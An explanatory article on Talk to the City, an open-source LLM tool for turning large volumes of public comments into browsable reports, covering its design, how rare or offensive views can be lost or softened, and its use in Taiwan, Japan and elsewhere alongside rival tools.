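# Talk to the City and the problem of summarizing mass public input faithfully with language models

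## What problem was Talk to the City built to solve?

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that turns large numbers of free-text opinions into a report that people can browse. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a nonprofit research lab, began designing it in February 2023. The tool uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, to restate what participants said as one-sentence claims. It groups these claims by topic and subtopic, with the participants' own words attached. AOI built it for people who have to act on what a population thinks, such as union leaders and government agencies. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was an early user.

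Suppose a city transport department asks residents an open question, "What should change about the buses?", and 4,000 people write back. The official in charge has a week before the council meets. At a hundred words an answer, reading all 400,000 words would take about 28 hours. The official could just finish in time, but would have to remember on Thursday whether a complaint had already appeared in Monday's batch, and how many people had made it. A team of analysts could draw up a list of themes, label every answer and count the labels, but few local bodies can pay for such a team. The official will probably read a sample, search for keywords, or ask a question with boxes to tick next time.

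### Reach against detail

AOI's case for Talk to the City begins with the limits of tick-box questions. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024), AOI's own account of its early projects, describes a trade-off in public consultation. Opinion polls reach many people but ask narrow questions, often with slanted wording. Focus groups draw out detail but have to stay small. The paper attributes both limits to the amount of text that human analysts can process. If that is right, software that could read responses competently and at low cost would ease the trade-off, and a consultation could be both large and open-ended.

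Others start from the same premise. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, which describes a project by Google's Jigsaw unit with more than 2,500 Americans, promises the breadth of polls with the depth of focus groups. The economists Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) write in *Conversations at Scale* that closed survey questions are easier to analyse, while open ones prime respondents less. If a poll asks only whether residents would prefer lower fares or more frequent buses, someone whose problem is a broken wheelchair ramp has to pick between two irrelevant answers. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), which describes Talk to the City to prospective users, accordingly recommends it for discussions where nobody yet knows which topics matter most and leaders want to avoid imposing a frame.

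According to the same document, a report on about a hundred paragraph-long responses usually cost less than $10. At that rate, processing the transport official's 4,000 answers would cost less than $400.

Talk to the City mainly addresses the analyst's bottleneck and does much less about a second version of the trade-off. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a long-standing tension in the theory of deliberation, in which the depth of exchange between people tends to fall as more of them take part. In such an exchange, people hear one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds. Software that reads 4,000 separate letters does not make the letter-writers talk to each other, and the AI Objectives Institute lists the lack of such feedback between participants among the tool's intentional limits.

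### Polis, and what a vote leaves out

Polis, an open-source survey tool in development since 2012, is the best-known earlier answer to the problem of scale. It avoids the reading problem by using almost no prose.

The convener writes some opening statements, such as "Buses should run after midnight". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. They cannot reply to one another, a restriction that *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) attributes to the wish to avoid adversarial exchanges. The software then builds a table of votes with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the two directions along which participants differ most and places everyone on a two-dimensional map.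 A clustering step then sorts people who are close together on the map into two to five opinion groups. The convener learns which statements divide the groups and which ones they agree on.

Polis works well enough that governments in several countries have used it. In *Polis*, its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), credit it with building shared understanding and discouraging trolling, and they take its record as proof that deliberation can grow beyond small in-person gatherings. Its reports also rest on a count of votes that anyone with the data can redo, an advantage no LLM summary can match.

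In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least a hundred voters, and could not reproduce the reported voter groups from the exported data, because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one but exports only the final state. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations.

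Participants also tend to see only a small part of the discussion. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available. About 16% of all participants wrote a statement. The software is more likely to show statements that earlier participants agreed with. It weights each statement partly by the square of a smoothed agreement rate, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agree votes and S is the number of all votes. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has a rate of 11/12, and one that everyone disagreed with has a rate of 1/12. All else equal, the software is then 121 times as likely to show the next participant the popular statement. If the first few readers reject an opinion, it may therefore seldom reach the people who share it. Gelauff notes that this weighting rule applied from 2018, lapsed because of a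 software bug in March 2025 and returned in July 2026.

A vote, by design, leaves out the reason for it. A nurse who finishes work at midnight and a bar owner who wants later customers can both agree that buses should run after midnight, and their votes are identical in the table. Someone who agrees only if fares stay the same is recorded the same way, because participants cannot attach conditions. In the talk *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, McKenzie made the related point that people change their preferences in general, and that collecting preferences does not bring out the reasoning and values underneath. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) describe a tradeoff in which existing systems gain scale by limiting what participants can do.

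Free text removes the limit but brings back the official's problem. Software can add up Polis data, which makes writing the report, as Turan and McKenzie say, a straightforward quantitative task. Before anyone can count the views in two letters about buses, someone has to decide what each letter asserts and whether the two assert the same thing in different words. Those are judgements about meaning, and Turan and McKenzie argue that AI text generation was not precise enough for this kind of work before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The Polis community was also looking at LLMs. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) examined what the models could add to the voting system, and warned that limits on how much text a model could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. Talk to the City accepts Polis data as input, so the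 two approaches can also be used together.

### How the project began

AOI was founded by Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who had spent many years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes the institute as a new nonprofit to work on artificial intelligence and "transformations of capitalism". Eckersley died in September 2022. According to IAPP (2023), the privacy professionals' association, the AI entrepreneur Deger Turan then took over the institute, which aimed to steer AI's objectives rather than slow its progress. Under Turan, the institute said its goal was AI and economic systems with "genuine human objectives at their core", to be achieved through broad public input and scalable cooperation.

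Talk to the City belonged to the cooperation part. In a post introducing its research, the AI Objectives Institute listed it under "scalable coordination", next to work on making institutions and AI systems governable and on protecting human autonomy. The design in that post, which differs from the later tool, grouped the answers to a questionnaire into distinct viewpoints and gave each viewpoint its own chatbot, so that a policymaker could question a simulated citizens' assembly. Such a chatbot will answer questions that no participant addressed, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion an answer represents. AOI's later reports emphasized claims and quotes, which a reader can check.

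The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) presents the tool as a proof of concept on its archived project page, *Talk to the City*, which lists four research questions. The first is whether modern LLMs were "already reliable enough to prove helpful". The others are which interfaces help people understand a large body of opinion, how to reduce the safety and quality problems of current models, and how to be useful to other researchers. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced a single recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second AOI project, Moral Mirror, a prototype for AI-assisted journaling (*AI Objectives Institute*, 2023).

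The AI Objectives Institute's larger argument, which ties public consultation to the governance of AI, helps explain that funder's interest. The institute regards a failure to deal with existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as a failure of social coordination, so better public deliberation should lower the risk. It adds that solutions for technical systems may carry over to social ones, and vice versa, and refers readers to its whitepaper for more. In *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, Turan, Collins and colleagues give another reason: an AI that reliably does what its controllers want could still lead to dystopia if the controllers are malicious or the power structures around them dysfunctional. On this view, someone has to keep finding out what the public wants from AI as the technology changes. Turan and McKenzie hope for a "virtuous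 circle" in which better models improve the tools for consultation, and better consultation improves how models are governed.

The circle is weak at the step from a better report to a better decision. Turan and McKenzie offer precedents from older tools. In 2020 the UN adviser handling ceasefire talks in Libya used Remesh, a moderated survey platform, to learn what the public and the leaders on both sides needed, and Turan and McKenzie credit the results with helping to produce an agreement. But that adviser had sought the information and had a negotiation to use it in, whereas a city council can ignore even an excellent report. Konya and colleagues also decline to say what the right method would be for turning many opinions into one decision, and AOI's process card puts validated preference aggregation, such as voting with identity checks, outside Talk to the City's scope.

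### What a faithful summary has to do

All of this depends on the report being true to what people said. Turan and McKenzie ask for accurate, "high-fidelity" representation of all participants' opinions, including those that most people would call immoral. They warn that training models to be less offensive, partly by having people rate the models' answers, may bias how the models report offensive views.

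A working definition has three parts. A faithful summary invents nothing, merges no views that differ, and leaves out nothing that matters to the question. The usual names for the corresponding failures are hallucination, conflation and omission. Here are three invented answers from the bus consultation:

- "My shift ends at eleven and the last bus goes at half past ten."
- "I stopped taking the late bus because there's no light at the stop."
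- "Twice this month the driver couldn't get the ramp down, so I sat in my wheelchair and watched the bus leave."

A summary of them might read, "Residents want a better evening bus service." Nothing in it is made up, and the first two writers would both agree with it, but it merges two different needs. One writer needs a later bus and the other needs a lamp, so a council that paid for later buses to an unlit stop would help only one of them. The summary also leaves out the wheelchair user. The number of people who hold a view doesn't determine how much it matters. If only three people in 4,000 mention the ramp, a ranking by number of mentions will put it near the bottom, yet it may be the only complaint the city has a legal duty to fix.

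AOI saw both failures in its own early reports. One version of a report on workshops in Taiwan merged remarks about how often patients would need to go to hospital with remarks about how many people would accompany them, producing a single claim about caregivers' visits. In a project with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, a participant said that after leaving prison she found no housing and moved into an abandoned house, which she repaired over the years until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report included a claim about the need for better housing, but none listed her story among the supporting quotes.

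The failures also differ in how hard they are to catch. A reader can catch an invented claim in seconds by comparing it with the quote attached to it. To catch a merged claim, the reader has to read all the quotes filed under it and check whether they make the same point. An omitted view has no claim or quote in the report, so the official can find it only by going back to the 4,000 answers.

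## How does the tool turn thousands of opinions into a report, and where can meaning be lost?

AOI has built Talk to the City in two main ways. The 2023 design extracted claims from the responses and then grouped them. In the 2024 design, an LLM lists topics first and then assigns the claims to them. Both designs can lose an unusual complaint, but they tend to do so at different points.

### Grouping by similarity

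Deger Turan demonstrated the earlier design to staff of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the ministry's transcript of the meeting, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, records the steps. An LLM read the responses and wrote out the separate claims in them, which AOI called arguments at the time. One data set in the demonstration yielded 191 claims. The software turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Claims with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a clustering algorithm then grouped the claims whose numbers were close together.

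Finally, an LLM labelled each group. The label had to state the group's theme and what set it apart from the others. Turan explained that without the second requirement, every group in a consultation about AI would probably get a label about the internet and AI.

Some meaning could be lost before any grouping began. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, pointed out at the meeting that sarcasm may show only in someone's voice or face, and the software worked from transcripts. If a resident says "Lovely service, only three buses drove past me", an LLM reading the transcript might record praise. The software also didn't yet identify speakers. Turan mentioned recordings of two-person interviews where the software could not tell whether Žižek or Peterson had made a point.

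The clustering algorithm then determined what happened to a rare view. HDBSCAN forms groups where many claims lie close together and leaves out claims in sparse areas as noise. It doesn't need a preset number of groups, as the Japanese programmer nishio explains in *HDBSCAN*. Spectral clustering links each claim to its nearest neighbours and cuts the resulting network into a number of groups that the user sets in advance, so every claim is placed in a group.

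The groups that readers saw in the reports most likely came from spectral clustering rather than HDBSCAN, though descriptions of the tool conflict. After working with the code, nishio (2024) reported in *pTTTC2024-11-12* that the conventional version tries to put all the data into clusters, which HDBSCAN does not do. In *scheduled task*, nishio also planned to explain a new method based on HDBSCAN by contrasting it with spectral clustering. An earlier page by nishio, *Talk to the City*, describes the tool's clustering as BERTopic, a software package for finding topics in text, with HDBSCAN inside it. But HDBSCAN is only the usual choice in BERTopic, and users can replace it, according to the package's documentation page *Clustering*.

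The choice makes a large difference. In the 2024 experiment, nishio ran HDBSCAN on 7,574 statements from a project with Nippon TV on that year's Japanese general election, with a minimum group size of five. It found 79 groups containing 739 statements (9.8%) and left the rest ungrouped. Under that setting, the three residents' complaints about the wheelchair ramp in the bus consultation could not form a group on their own, however similar they were. In a sample of 1,000 statements, lowering the minimum to two raised the number of groups from 10 to 38, but nishio doubted that two similar statements should count as a group.

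Spectral clustering would put the ramp complaints into the nearest large group, perhaps one about rude drivers, and the LLM would then have to describe a group containing unrelated material. *Should UMAP results be clustered?* (2024), a programmer's note from the same month, argues that this forced grouping probably makes the LLM's descriptions worse. UMAP reduces each embedding to two coordinates so that the claims can appear as dots on a map. Each complaint would still have its own dot, but according to nishio, readers could find it only by resting the mouse on that dot, so they had to look at a few dots at random or go through all 7,000.

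Which method is better depends on the purpose, in nishio's judgement. Forced grouping gives an overview of everything people sent in, while dense groups give a commentator opinions that at least five statements support. Forced grouping hides a view held by three people under a label that describes other people's views, and dense groups leave it out.

### Topics first

In the 2024 design, the LLM also does the grouping. Turan and McKenzie, who used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, divide the process into four steps.

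In the first step, taxonomy generation, the LLM receives the full text of all the responses and returns a two-level list of topics and subtopics. For the bus consultation, the list might have a topic "Timetables" with the subtopics "Late-night services" and "Weekend services". If only three of 4,000 people mention the ramp, the list may have no place for their comments, and this gap affects everyone who holds that view.

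Turan and McKenzie see a direct tradeoff between the number of topics and their clarity. In the report on the Taiwanese workshops, AOI allowed up to ten subtopics per topic, and the LLM used all ten. Two of them were "Workshop and Discussion", about the possible effects of taking part, and "Workshop Experience", about how taking part felt. These are different subjects, but a list full of such pairs is tiring to skim. A stricter limit would have shortened the report but grouped more unlike ideas under the same heading. Turan and McKenzie kept the long list because its readers did not need a brief summary. They note that human analysts also struggle to write a short, clear list for varied material, and suggest splitting such a consultation into several reports so that each list covers a narrower range of opinions.

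In the second step, claim extraction, the LLM goes back through the responses one at a time. It extracts the key claims and files each one under a topic and subtopic, with the words it came from. The ramp complaint can get lost here in two ways. The LLM may not extract it as a key claim, or may file it under "Driver behaviour" because the writer mentioned the driver. Either way, an official looking for accessibility problems won't find it. The claim's wording can also differ from the speaker's. The AI Objectives Institute reports that in the Michigan project, the LLM used the word "convict", which went against the norms of the community it was describing.

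In the third step, deduplication, the LLM compares the claims within each subtopic, merges equivalent ones and pools their quotes. Without this step, 200 people who want a later bus would produce 200 nearly identical lines. But the LLM can also merge claims that are only similar, as it did with the Taiwanese remarks about hospital visits. Both remarks were questions, one about whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer visits by patients and the other about whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying them. The report turned them into a single prediction: "Technological advancements may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital."

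Neither participant had said this. A health ministry needs to know about the first question to plan outpatient clinics and about the second to plan support for families. Turan and McKenzie link the mistake to the pressure to be brief, because an LLM that has to reduce varied material to a few headings often joins ideas that only partly overlap.

The fourth step sorts the topics by number of claims and produces the report. A small topic goes to the bottom, where a busy reader may not reach it. The number of claims is also a poor guide to how many people raised a topic. The 12 Michigan participants produced between 30 and 79 claims each, so the participant with the most claims carried more than twice as much weight as the one with the fewest. Turan and McKenzie do not specify whether a merged claim counts once or once for every person who made it.

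Letting an LLM choose what is interesting would not obviously be better. nishio had an LLM score groups of public comments on AI by how interesting they were, and found the low-scoring groups more interesting and less familiar than the high-scoring ones.

The code that AOI has published since then keeps the same basic structure. The README (the introductory file) of *Talk to the City* describes a nested tree of topics and subtopics. The tool now runs as a hosted website as well as on a user's own computers, and a separate server handles the LLM's work. An adapted copy of the code, also titled *Talk to the City*, shows that users can write separate instructions for clustering (arranging claims in the tree), extraction and deduplication. If the responses come from a Google Sheet, the user can also limit each email address to one submission, which makes it harder for one person to push a topic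 up the ranking by submitting many times.

Neither README describes an automatic check that a quote matches the original response. Such a check would be easy to build, because a text search of the participant's response would catch an altered or invented quote. The search could not establish whether a genuine quote supports the claim above it, and in the hospital example both quotes could be genuine.

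### How losses add up

Small error rates at each step can still be a problem for rare views. For example, suppose a claim survives only if the taxonomy has a place for it, the LLM extracts and files it correctly, and deduplication leaves it intact. If each of these happens independently with probability 0.95, the claim survives with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

Three people have complained about the ramp. If their claims run these risks independently, the chance of losing all three is about 0.14³, or 0.3%, which the official could reasonably accept.

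But the independence assumption is wrong for the first step because all three claims depend on the same taxonomy. If the taxonomy has no place for the ramp, which happens 5% of the time, all three can disappear together. If it does, each claim still has to survive the other two steps, and the chance that all three fail there is about 0.1%. The total chance of losing the view is therefore about 5.1%, roughly seventeen times the earlier figure. In both versions 86% of claims survive on average, so a low error rate per claim does not show that rare views survive.

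The chance that the taxonomy misses this complaint may be higher than 5%. That figure is for an average claim, and an LLM summarizing 4,000 answers is presumably more likely to overlook a subject that three people raised than one that 300 raised.

### Opinions that a model may soften

Turan and McKenzie fear that training models to be inoffensive biases them, which may put unpopular opinions at further risk. They have in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. Reluctance to offend is useful in a chatbot that speaks for a company but may be harmful in a tool that has to report what other people think.

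Suppose a resident writes that the city should stop running night buses for drunks. An LLM trained to be polite might record this as "some residents question the cost of late services". The resident resents the passengers, not the cost, but an official who reads only the extracted claim will not learn that. If the council responds by making the night service cheaper, it will not have addressed the resident's complaint.

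Turan and McKenzie raise this as a possibility but do not measure it. If they are right, it would matter more than random mistakes of the same frequency. Random mistakes are scattered among residents, but a model whose training made it less likely to repeat an opinion would tend to mishandle the claims of everyone who holds it, as happens when the taxonomy has a gap.

### Talking to a cluster

The 2023 version also had a chat feature that let users pick a group of claims and question it as if it were a spokesperson. Turan told the Ministry of Digital Affairs that the software gave an LLM everything in the group as context for its answers. Turan then asked whether the AI would represent the community accurately, and answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not." For that reason, Turan would not have launched it as a way for AI to fix democracy.

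Like the chatbots in AOI's first design, the feature can answer questions that no participant addressed. It also gives one answer for a whole group. An official who asked the "late-night services" group about higher fares would get a single reply, even if the nurse and the bar owner disagreed about paying for later buses.

Turan saw more promise in the chat as a tool for researchers, who could use it to look for cruxes, the points on which two groups disagree, and take those to a real town hall. Users who tried the chat often did not know what to ask. In the Michigan project, AOI instead put participants who disagreed in touch with each other, which Turan said had worked very well. At the meeting, Turan proposed moving the chat into a separate code repository so that people who distrusted it could still use the reports.

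### What each safeguard can catch

AOI relies most on grounding, which links each claim to the words behind it. As the bus answers showed, readers can use these links to spot an invented claim quickly and a merged claim with patience, but they can't use them to find a view that was left out. They can also catch a softened claim by opening the quote.

The quotes also have to be long enough to show a participant's reasoning. In a trial with the Mina Foundation, a blockchain organization, Turan and McKenzie found that they were often too short. Video helps more because it keeps some of the tone that Tang found missing from transcripts. The Michigan report linked claims to clips of the interviews.

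Users can shape the report earlier in the process by editing the prompts. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) found four settings the most useful: the number of groups, suggested themes for the main ones, the length of quotes, and how aggressively the LLM merges duplicates. An official who knows that the city has legal duties to disabled passengers can suggest "Accessibility" as a theme, so that comments about the ramp have a group to fit into. AOI revised its instructions for the Taiwanese data after most topics in its first attempt had "AI" in the title. Trying several versions is practical because a report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to generate, according to the README of the adapted copy of *Talk to the City*.

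But the official can suggest themes only for complaints that he or she already suspects exist. Suggested themes also bring back some of the convener's framing, which open questions were supposed to avoid. And some of AOI's less technical users found editing a prompt intimidating.

Human review can find things that nobody suspected. Turan and McKenzie propose that participants do their own quick analysis and compare it with the LLM's, and they caution that a difference between the two is not always an error. This is feasible at a workshop, where participants heard the discussion. With 4,000 written answers, a reviewer will probably read a sample. A random sample of 200 has only about a 14% chance of including even one of the three ramp complaints, so reviewing a sample is much better at finding a common view that the LLM has distorted than a rare one it has dropped.

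The last safeguard is to ask the participants, who know what they meant and can spot a softened claim or a bad merge that looks plausible to everyone else. In AOI's Michigan project, each participant reviewed the claims drawn from their interview before the report became final. They could flag a claim as inaccurate or filed under the wrong topic, or ask for it to be removed. These options covered only claims the LLM had already written. AOI could have used the same review to find omissions by also asking participants what they had said that was missing.

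## Where has the tool been used, and what has been built since?

Four projects in Taiwan involved Talk to the City in its first year. They had different organizers and kinds of input, and only the last has a detailed published account.

### Taiwan

The first was a 2023 consultation on generative AI, for which the Ministry of Digital Affairs held and filmed workshops in Taipei and Tainan. According to the ministry's transcript of their meeting, Audrey Tang told Deger Turan that the ministry had no way to import the video into Talk to the City. People did much of the careful reading and summarizing by hand. The ministry then used the workshop transcripts, without Talk to the City, to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, with written principles drawn from what participants had said.

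The second project was a report on views about same-sex marriage. Turan and McKenzie describe it as a large-scale consultation prompted by recent policy proposals. Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage in 2019, four years before AOI began designing the tool, so the report can't have influenced legalization there.

The third use came before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, when the tool analysed past interviews with the Kuomintang and Democratic Progressive Party candidates and produced a report on each candidate's platform. This is probably easier than summarizing public input, since a report on one politician doesn't have to weigh thousands of speakers against each other.

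In late 2023, the Taiwan AI Academy led the AI Assembly, a project that held five workshops with more than 400 participants and collected over 2,000 opinions. The questions came from interviews with experts, and participants received reading material in advance. The workshop on language models used small groups. The one on AI and web3 (blockchain-based internet services) used a "fishbowl", where people decide on the spot whether to join a small panel or stay in the audience. The organizers transcribed the discussions, sorted the opinions under five questions and used GPT-4 to classify them further. They then summarized the material in several ways, including manual review, Polis and Talk to the City.

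Each workshop had its own subject: language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, web3 or education. The Talk to the City report had a main topic for each subject, plus topics that ran across several workshops, including "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society". Turan and McKenzie think a human analyst would probably have kept to the five official subjects, which is plausible, but they had no human-written report to compare against. Those two cross-workshop headings are so broad that a reader would have to open them to learn what they cover.

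Staff from AOI and the ministry afterwards interviewed several people who had used other online deliberation tools. The interviewees agreed that the report conveyed context and nuance better than earlier tools. One member of Taiwan's civic technology community said that it could help participants understand an issue in more philosophical depth, whereas Polis was closer to a traditional poll and showed what particular groups preferred. Others thought the summary was less biased than one written by an opinionated person, and easier for outsiders to follow. These reactions are useful, but the interviewers had helped make the tool or the report, and interviewees could find a summary clear without knowing what it had left out.

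Turan and McKenzie do not report any law, budget or official decision in Taiwan that changed because of the tool. They point out that ordinary public hearings there also tend to have little effect on policy.

### "A glorified focus group"

Tang had criticized the tool before most of this evidence appeared, saying at the meeting with Turan that without the ability to find cruxes, or even to synthesize them, it would be "just a glorified focus group". Tang also spoke of bridging statements, which people on opposing sides can accept. Tang wanted the ministry's staff to use the tool on their internal discussions so that they would understand its limits before offering it to the public.

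The bus consultation shows what Tang was asking for. From a Talk to the City report, the official can learn that some residents want later buses and others want lower fares, but not whether the people who want later buses would pay more for them, because nobody asked them to respond to the other group. Listing the two demands side by side may suggest a conflict that doesn't exist. Tang's comparison is a little harsh, since no focus group has 4,000 members, but collecting more answers doesn't show how residents would react to each other.

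One remedy is to collect votes along with the text. The Recursive Public pilot did this in 2023, with money from an OpenAI grant programme on democratic input to AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and AOI recruited an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212. More than 700 of them took part in the online consultations. The international participants were far from representative of the world's population. About half lived in the UK, about half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men.

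Participants first proposed priorities for governing AI and voted on them in Polis, which grouped people who voted alike. Talk to the City then grouped the statements by meaning, which suited an open question where people from different camps might share a priority. Talk to the City combined several algorithms, including HDBSCAN and spectral clustering, which may be why other descriptions of its clustering conflict.

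The resulting map had nine coloured groups. An analyst wrote the descriptions by hand, and Devine and colleagues concede that another analyst could reasonably have written different ones. The analyst suspected that one group, "Democratisation and security", was really two, with a wide gap on the map between statements about democratic control and those about hacking and manipulation.

The map was also poorly suited to finding cruxes, because it excluded any proposal that split the participants in half. The team kept only statements that had more than five votes and on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the total from 389 to 250. When Devine and colleagues call geopolitics more divisive than digital rights, they are comparing only the statements that passed this filter.

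The pilot's sharpest disagreement came in a separate Polis discussion about whether AI should follow universal principles or local norms. In that discussion, 144 people agreed and 106 disagreed that tools like ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. Finding this disagreement took a vote, which supports Tang's point. The results went to OpenAI, but Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked the robust decision-making step that Taiwan's parliament had provided in earlier vTaiwan projects.

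The Mina Foundation, a blockchain organization, ran a trial in which its members were asked to vote on proposals for running the network and explain their votes, so that a report could show the count together with the reasons. Fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason. The report had few topics, and far fewer claims under each subtopic than other reports with similar numbers of respondents. Turan and McKenzie attribute this to weak incentives rather than to the LLM. Mina members were asked to fill in a form, whereas workshop participants in Taiwan talked with others in person, and participants in the Michigan interviews knew that the report might help change policies that affected them.

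### Japan, from volunteers to a city government

In Japan, the tool spread mainly through programmers and one political candidate. In 2024, the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs collected public comments on a draft policy about AI and copyright. Nishio, the programmer whose clustering experiments appeared earlier, used Talk to the City to extract 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people's comments (*TTTC*, 2024). He did this independently of the agency. AOI later made its own version, with two levels of topics. Because the comments were public, outsiders could produce a rival summary of a government consultation, a check that few agencies face.

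The same year, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo and used the tool to read reactions to the campaign. Nishio reports in *Plurality in Japan* that the team collected posts on X that quoted Anno's own, removed offensive ones with an automatic filter called Perspective API, and mapped the remaining 1,191. The map covered only people who engaged with one candidate online. That may be enough for a candidate looking for ways to improve a manifesto, but it would be a bad basis for claims about opinion in Tokyo as a whole. The filter also raises a stronger version of Turan and McKenzie's worry that models soften offensive views, because it removed offensive posts entirely.

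In a conversation with Anno quoted on the page *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio made a complaint similar to Tang's, that people who saw the dots on the map had no place to gather and discuss them. At most, someone might notice a post with the campaign's hashtag.

That October the broadcaster Nippon TV used the tool to cover the general election. Nishio writes in *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening* that its programme *news zero* showed groupings of more than 38,000 posts from X. Anno's team improved the code for the broadcast, adding a list of favourite comments and a layout for phones. Nishio argued that the approach breaks filter bubbles by showing viewers opinions they would otherwise miss. But it can show only opinions that people post on X, and some algorithms can leave nine-tenths of those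 posts outside any group, as happened in the earlier clustering experiment on data from this project.

The strongest claim that the tool affected a policy comes from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. On 31 January 2025 it announced that it had updated its long-term strategy after analysing 27,915 comments with Talk to the City and other methods, as Nishio recounts in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. Anno, who by then was advising the city's digital agency, reported in slides for a Japanese government panel, *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介* (an introduction to digital democracy projects), that the city received about a hundred times as many comments as before and did in a day work that had taken weeks by hand. The city also published its prompts.

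Anno credits the analysis with showing that officials had overlooked support for young people. It also led them to split the strategy's single heading for safety and security into disaster preparedness and public order. If this is right, the tool changed the content and structure of an official plan. But Anno had helped to run the exercise, and the slides do not list the measures for young people that the city would otherwise have left out. After the hundredfold rise in comments, anyone who read a decent sample might also have noticed the gap without the tool.

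### Kouchou AI

Anno then launched Digital Democracy 2030, a project to build open-source civic software. In March 2025 it released Kouchou AI (広聴AI), whose name roughly means "broad listening AI". Nishio writes in *public information AI* that Kouchou AI partly uses Talk to the City. Hiroshima Prefecture, which tested Kouchou AI in the 2025 fiscal year, calls it a version of AOI's tool improved for use in Japan.

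Like AOI's 2023 design, Kouchou AI extracts opinions first and groups them afterwards. It adds two levels of groups that readers can open, an option to show only dense clusters of similar opinions, and an interface for people who don't write code. Anno's launch announcement also listed a planned defence against "majority attack", presumably meaning campaigns that flood a consultation with one opinion.

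Hiroshima's test is valuable because it put the original answers side by side with the opinions extracted from them. The prefecture asked residents what future they would like to build through digitalization and received 2,953 free-text answers, some of them 3,000 characters long. Kouchou AI, using GPT-4o, extracted 3,179 opinions in about 15 minutes. One official said sorting a collection like this by hand used to take several days.

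The staff ran the same answers through the tool's standard prompt and through their own longer prompt, which explained the consultation. A resident with experience of disability services had proposed that when people receive a disability certificate, the authorities tell them about a website listing those services. The standard prompt reduced this to a wish for better information. The staff's prompt kept the certificate and the website, the details an official could act on.

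The staff's longer prompt did worse on a short answer. One resident had written only "application for oversized garbage", and the LLM turned this into a request to digitalize the application and make it easier. That is a reasonable guess given the question, but the resident could as easily have been praising an existing online form. The standard prompt also invented a need for information about applications. When someone answered "I don't know", the standard prompt produced an opinion that the question was unclear and needed more detail, while the staff's prompt dropped the answer.

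The prompt affected the headings just as much. With the standard prompt, 16 of 20 main headings contained the word "digital", which was uninformative in a consultation about digitalization. With the staff's prompt, the number fell to 6. Some grouping problems remained despite the new prompt and the two-level design. One main group combined local safety with tourism, and support for elderly people appeared in several subgroups.

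Hiroshima Prefecture concludes that officials should check the original answers, and that governments should publish the prompts and name the model so that others can check for bias. The test gives no overall error rate, and Digital Democracy 2030 helped the prefecture run the tool. Still, the test shows better than most makers' demonstrations how a summary can change what a resident asked for.

### The original tool and its rivals

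AOI's own version of Talk to the City continued after the first projects ended. In a September 2025 copy of its code page, the README describes the tool, now called T3C, as an open-source service that visitors could try online. It is unclear how actively AOI was maintaining it in late 2026. By then, other groups had built tools for the same problem without using its code, and each addresses a different weakness.

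Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses an LLM to sort statements by topic and summarize them, but it relies on participants' votes to determine which statements count as common ground and which divide people. That supplies some of what Tang found missing. In early 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it with Polis to plan the area's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 statements and cast more than a million votes. The average participant voted on only about 3% of the statements, so a rare complaint still depended on the software showing it to the right people.

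The UK government's Consult has officials check the list of topics, the most fragile part of Talk to the City's 2024 design. An LLM proposes themes, officials correct the list, and the LLM then assigns each response to the themes. The Scottish Government tried Consult in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the UK government reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials had. The list will miss any subject that neither the LLM nor the officials think of, and letting users suggest themes to Talk to the City has the same limitation. Agreement on the main themes is also weak evidence that Consult finds the rare ones.

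VoicesView, the newest of the four, makes it easier to check a summary against its sources. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues describe it in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026). They built it from recordings of city council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle, where residents can speak for two or three minutes each. A user chooses or types an issue, and the software finds ten relevant comments. An LLM then summarizes them, with instructions to cite a comment for every claim and describe any disagreement. Clicking on a citation opens the video where the resident spoke, so the user can hear whether the resident was being sarcastic, which was one of Tang's worries.

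The drawback is that a summary draws on only ten comments, out of 647 in Ann Arbor or 1,292 in Seattle, and its citations don't show what the other speakers said. The index also leaves out comments shorter than 200 characters, to get rid of remarks like "Can you hear me now?". The wheelchair user's complaint about the bus ramp is 108 characters long, so if that were all the resident said, no search would find it.

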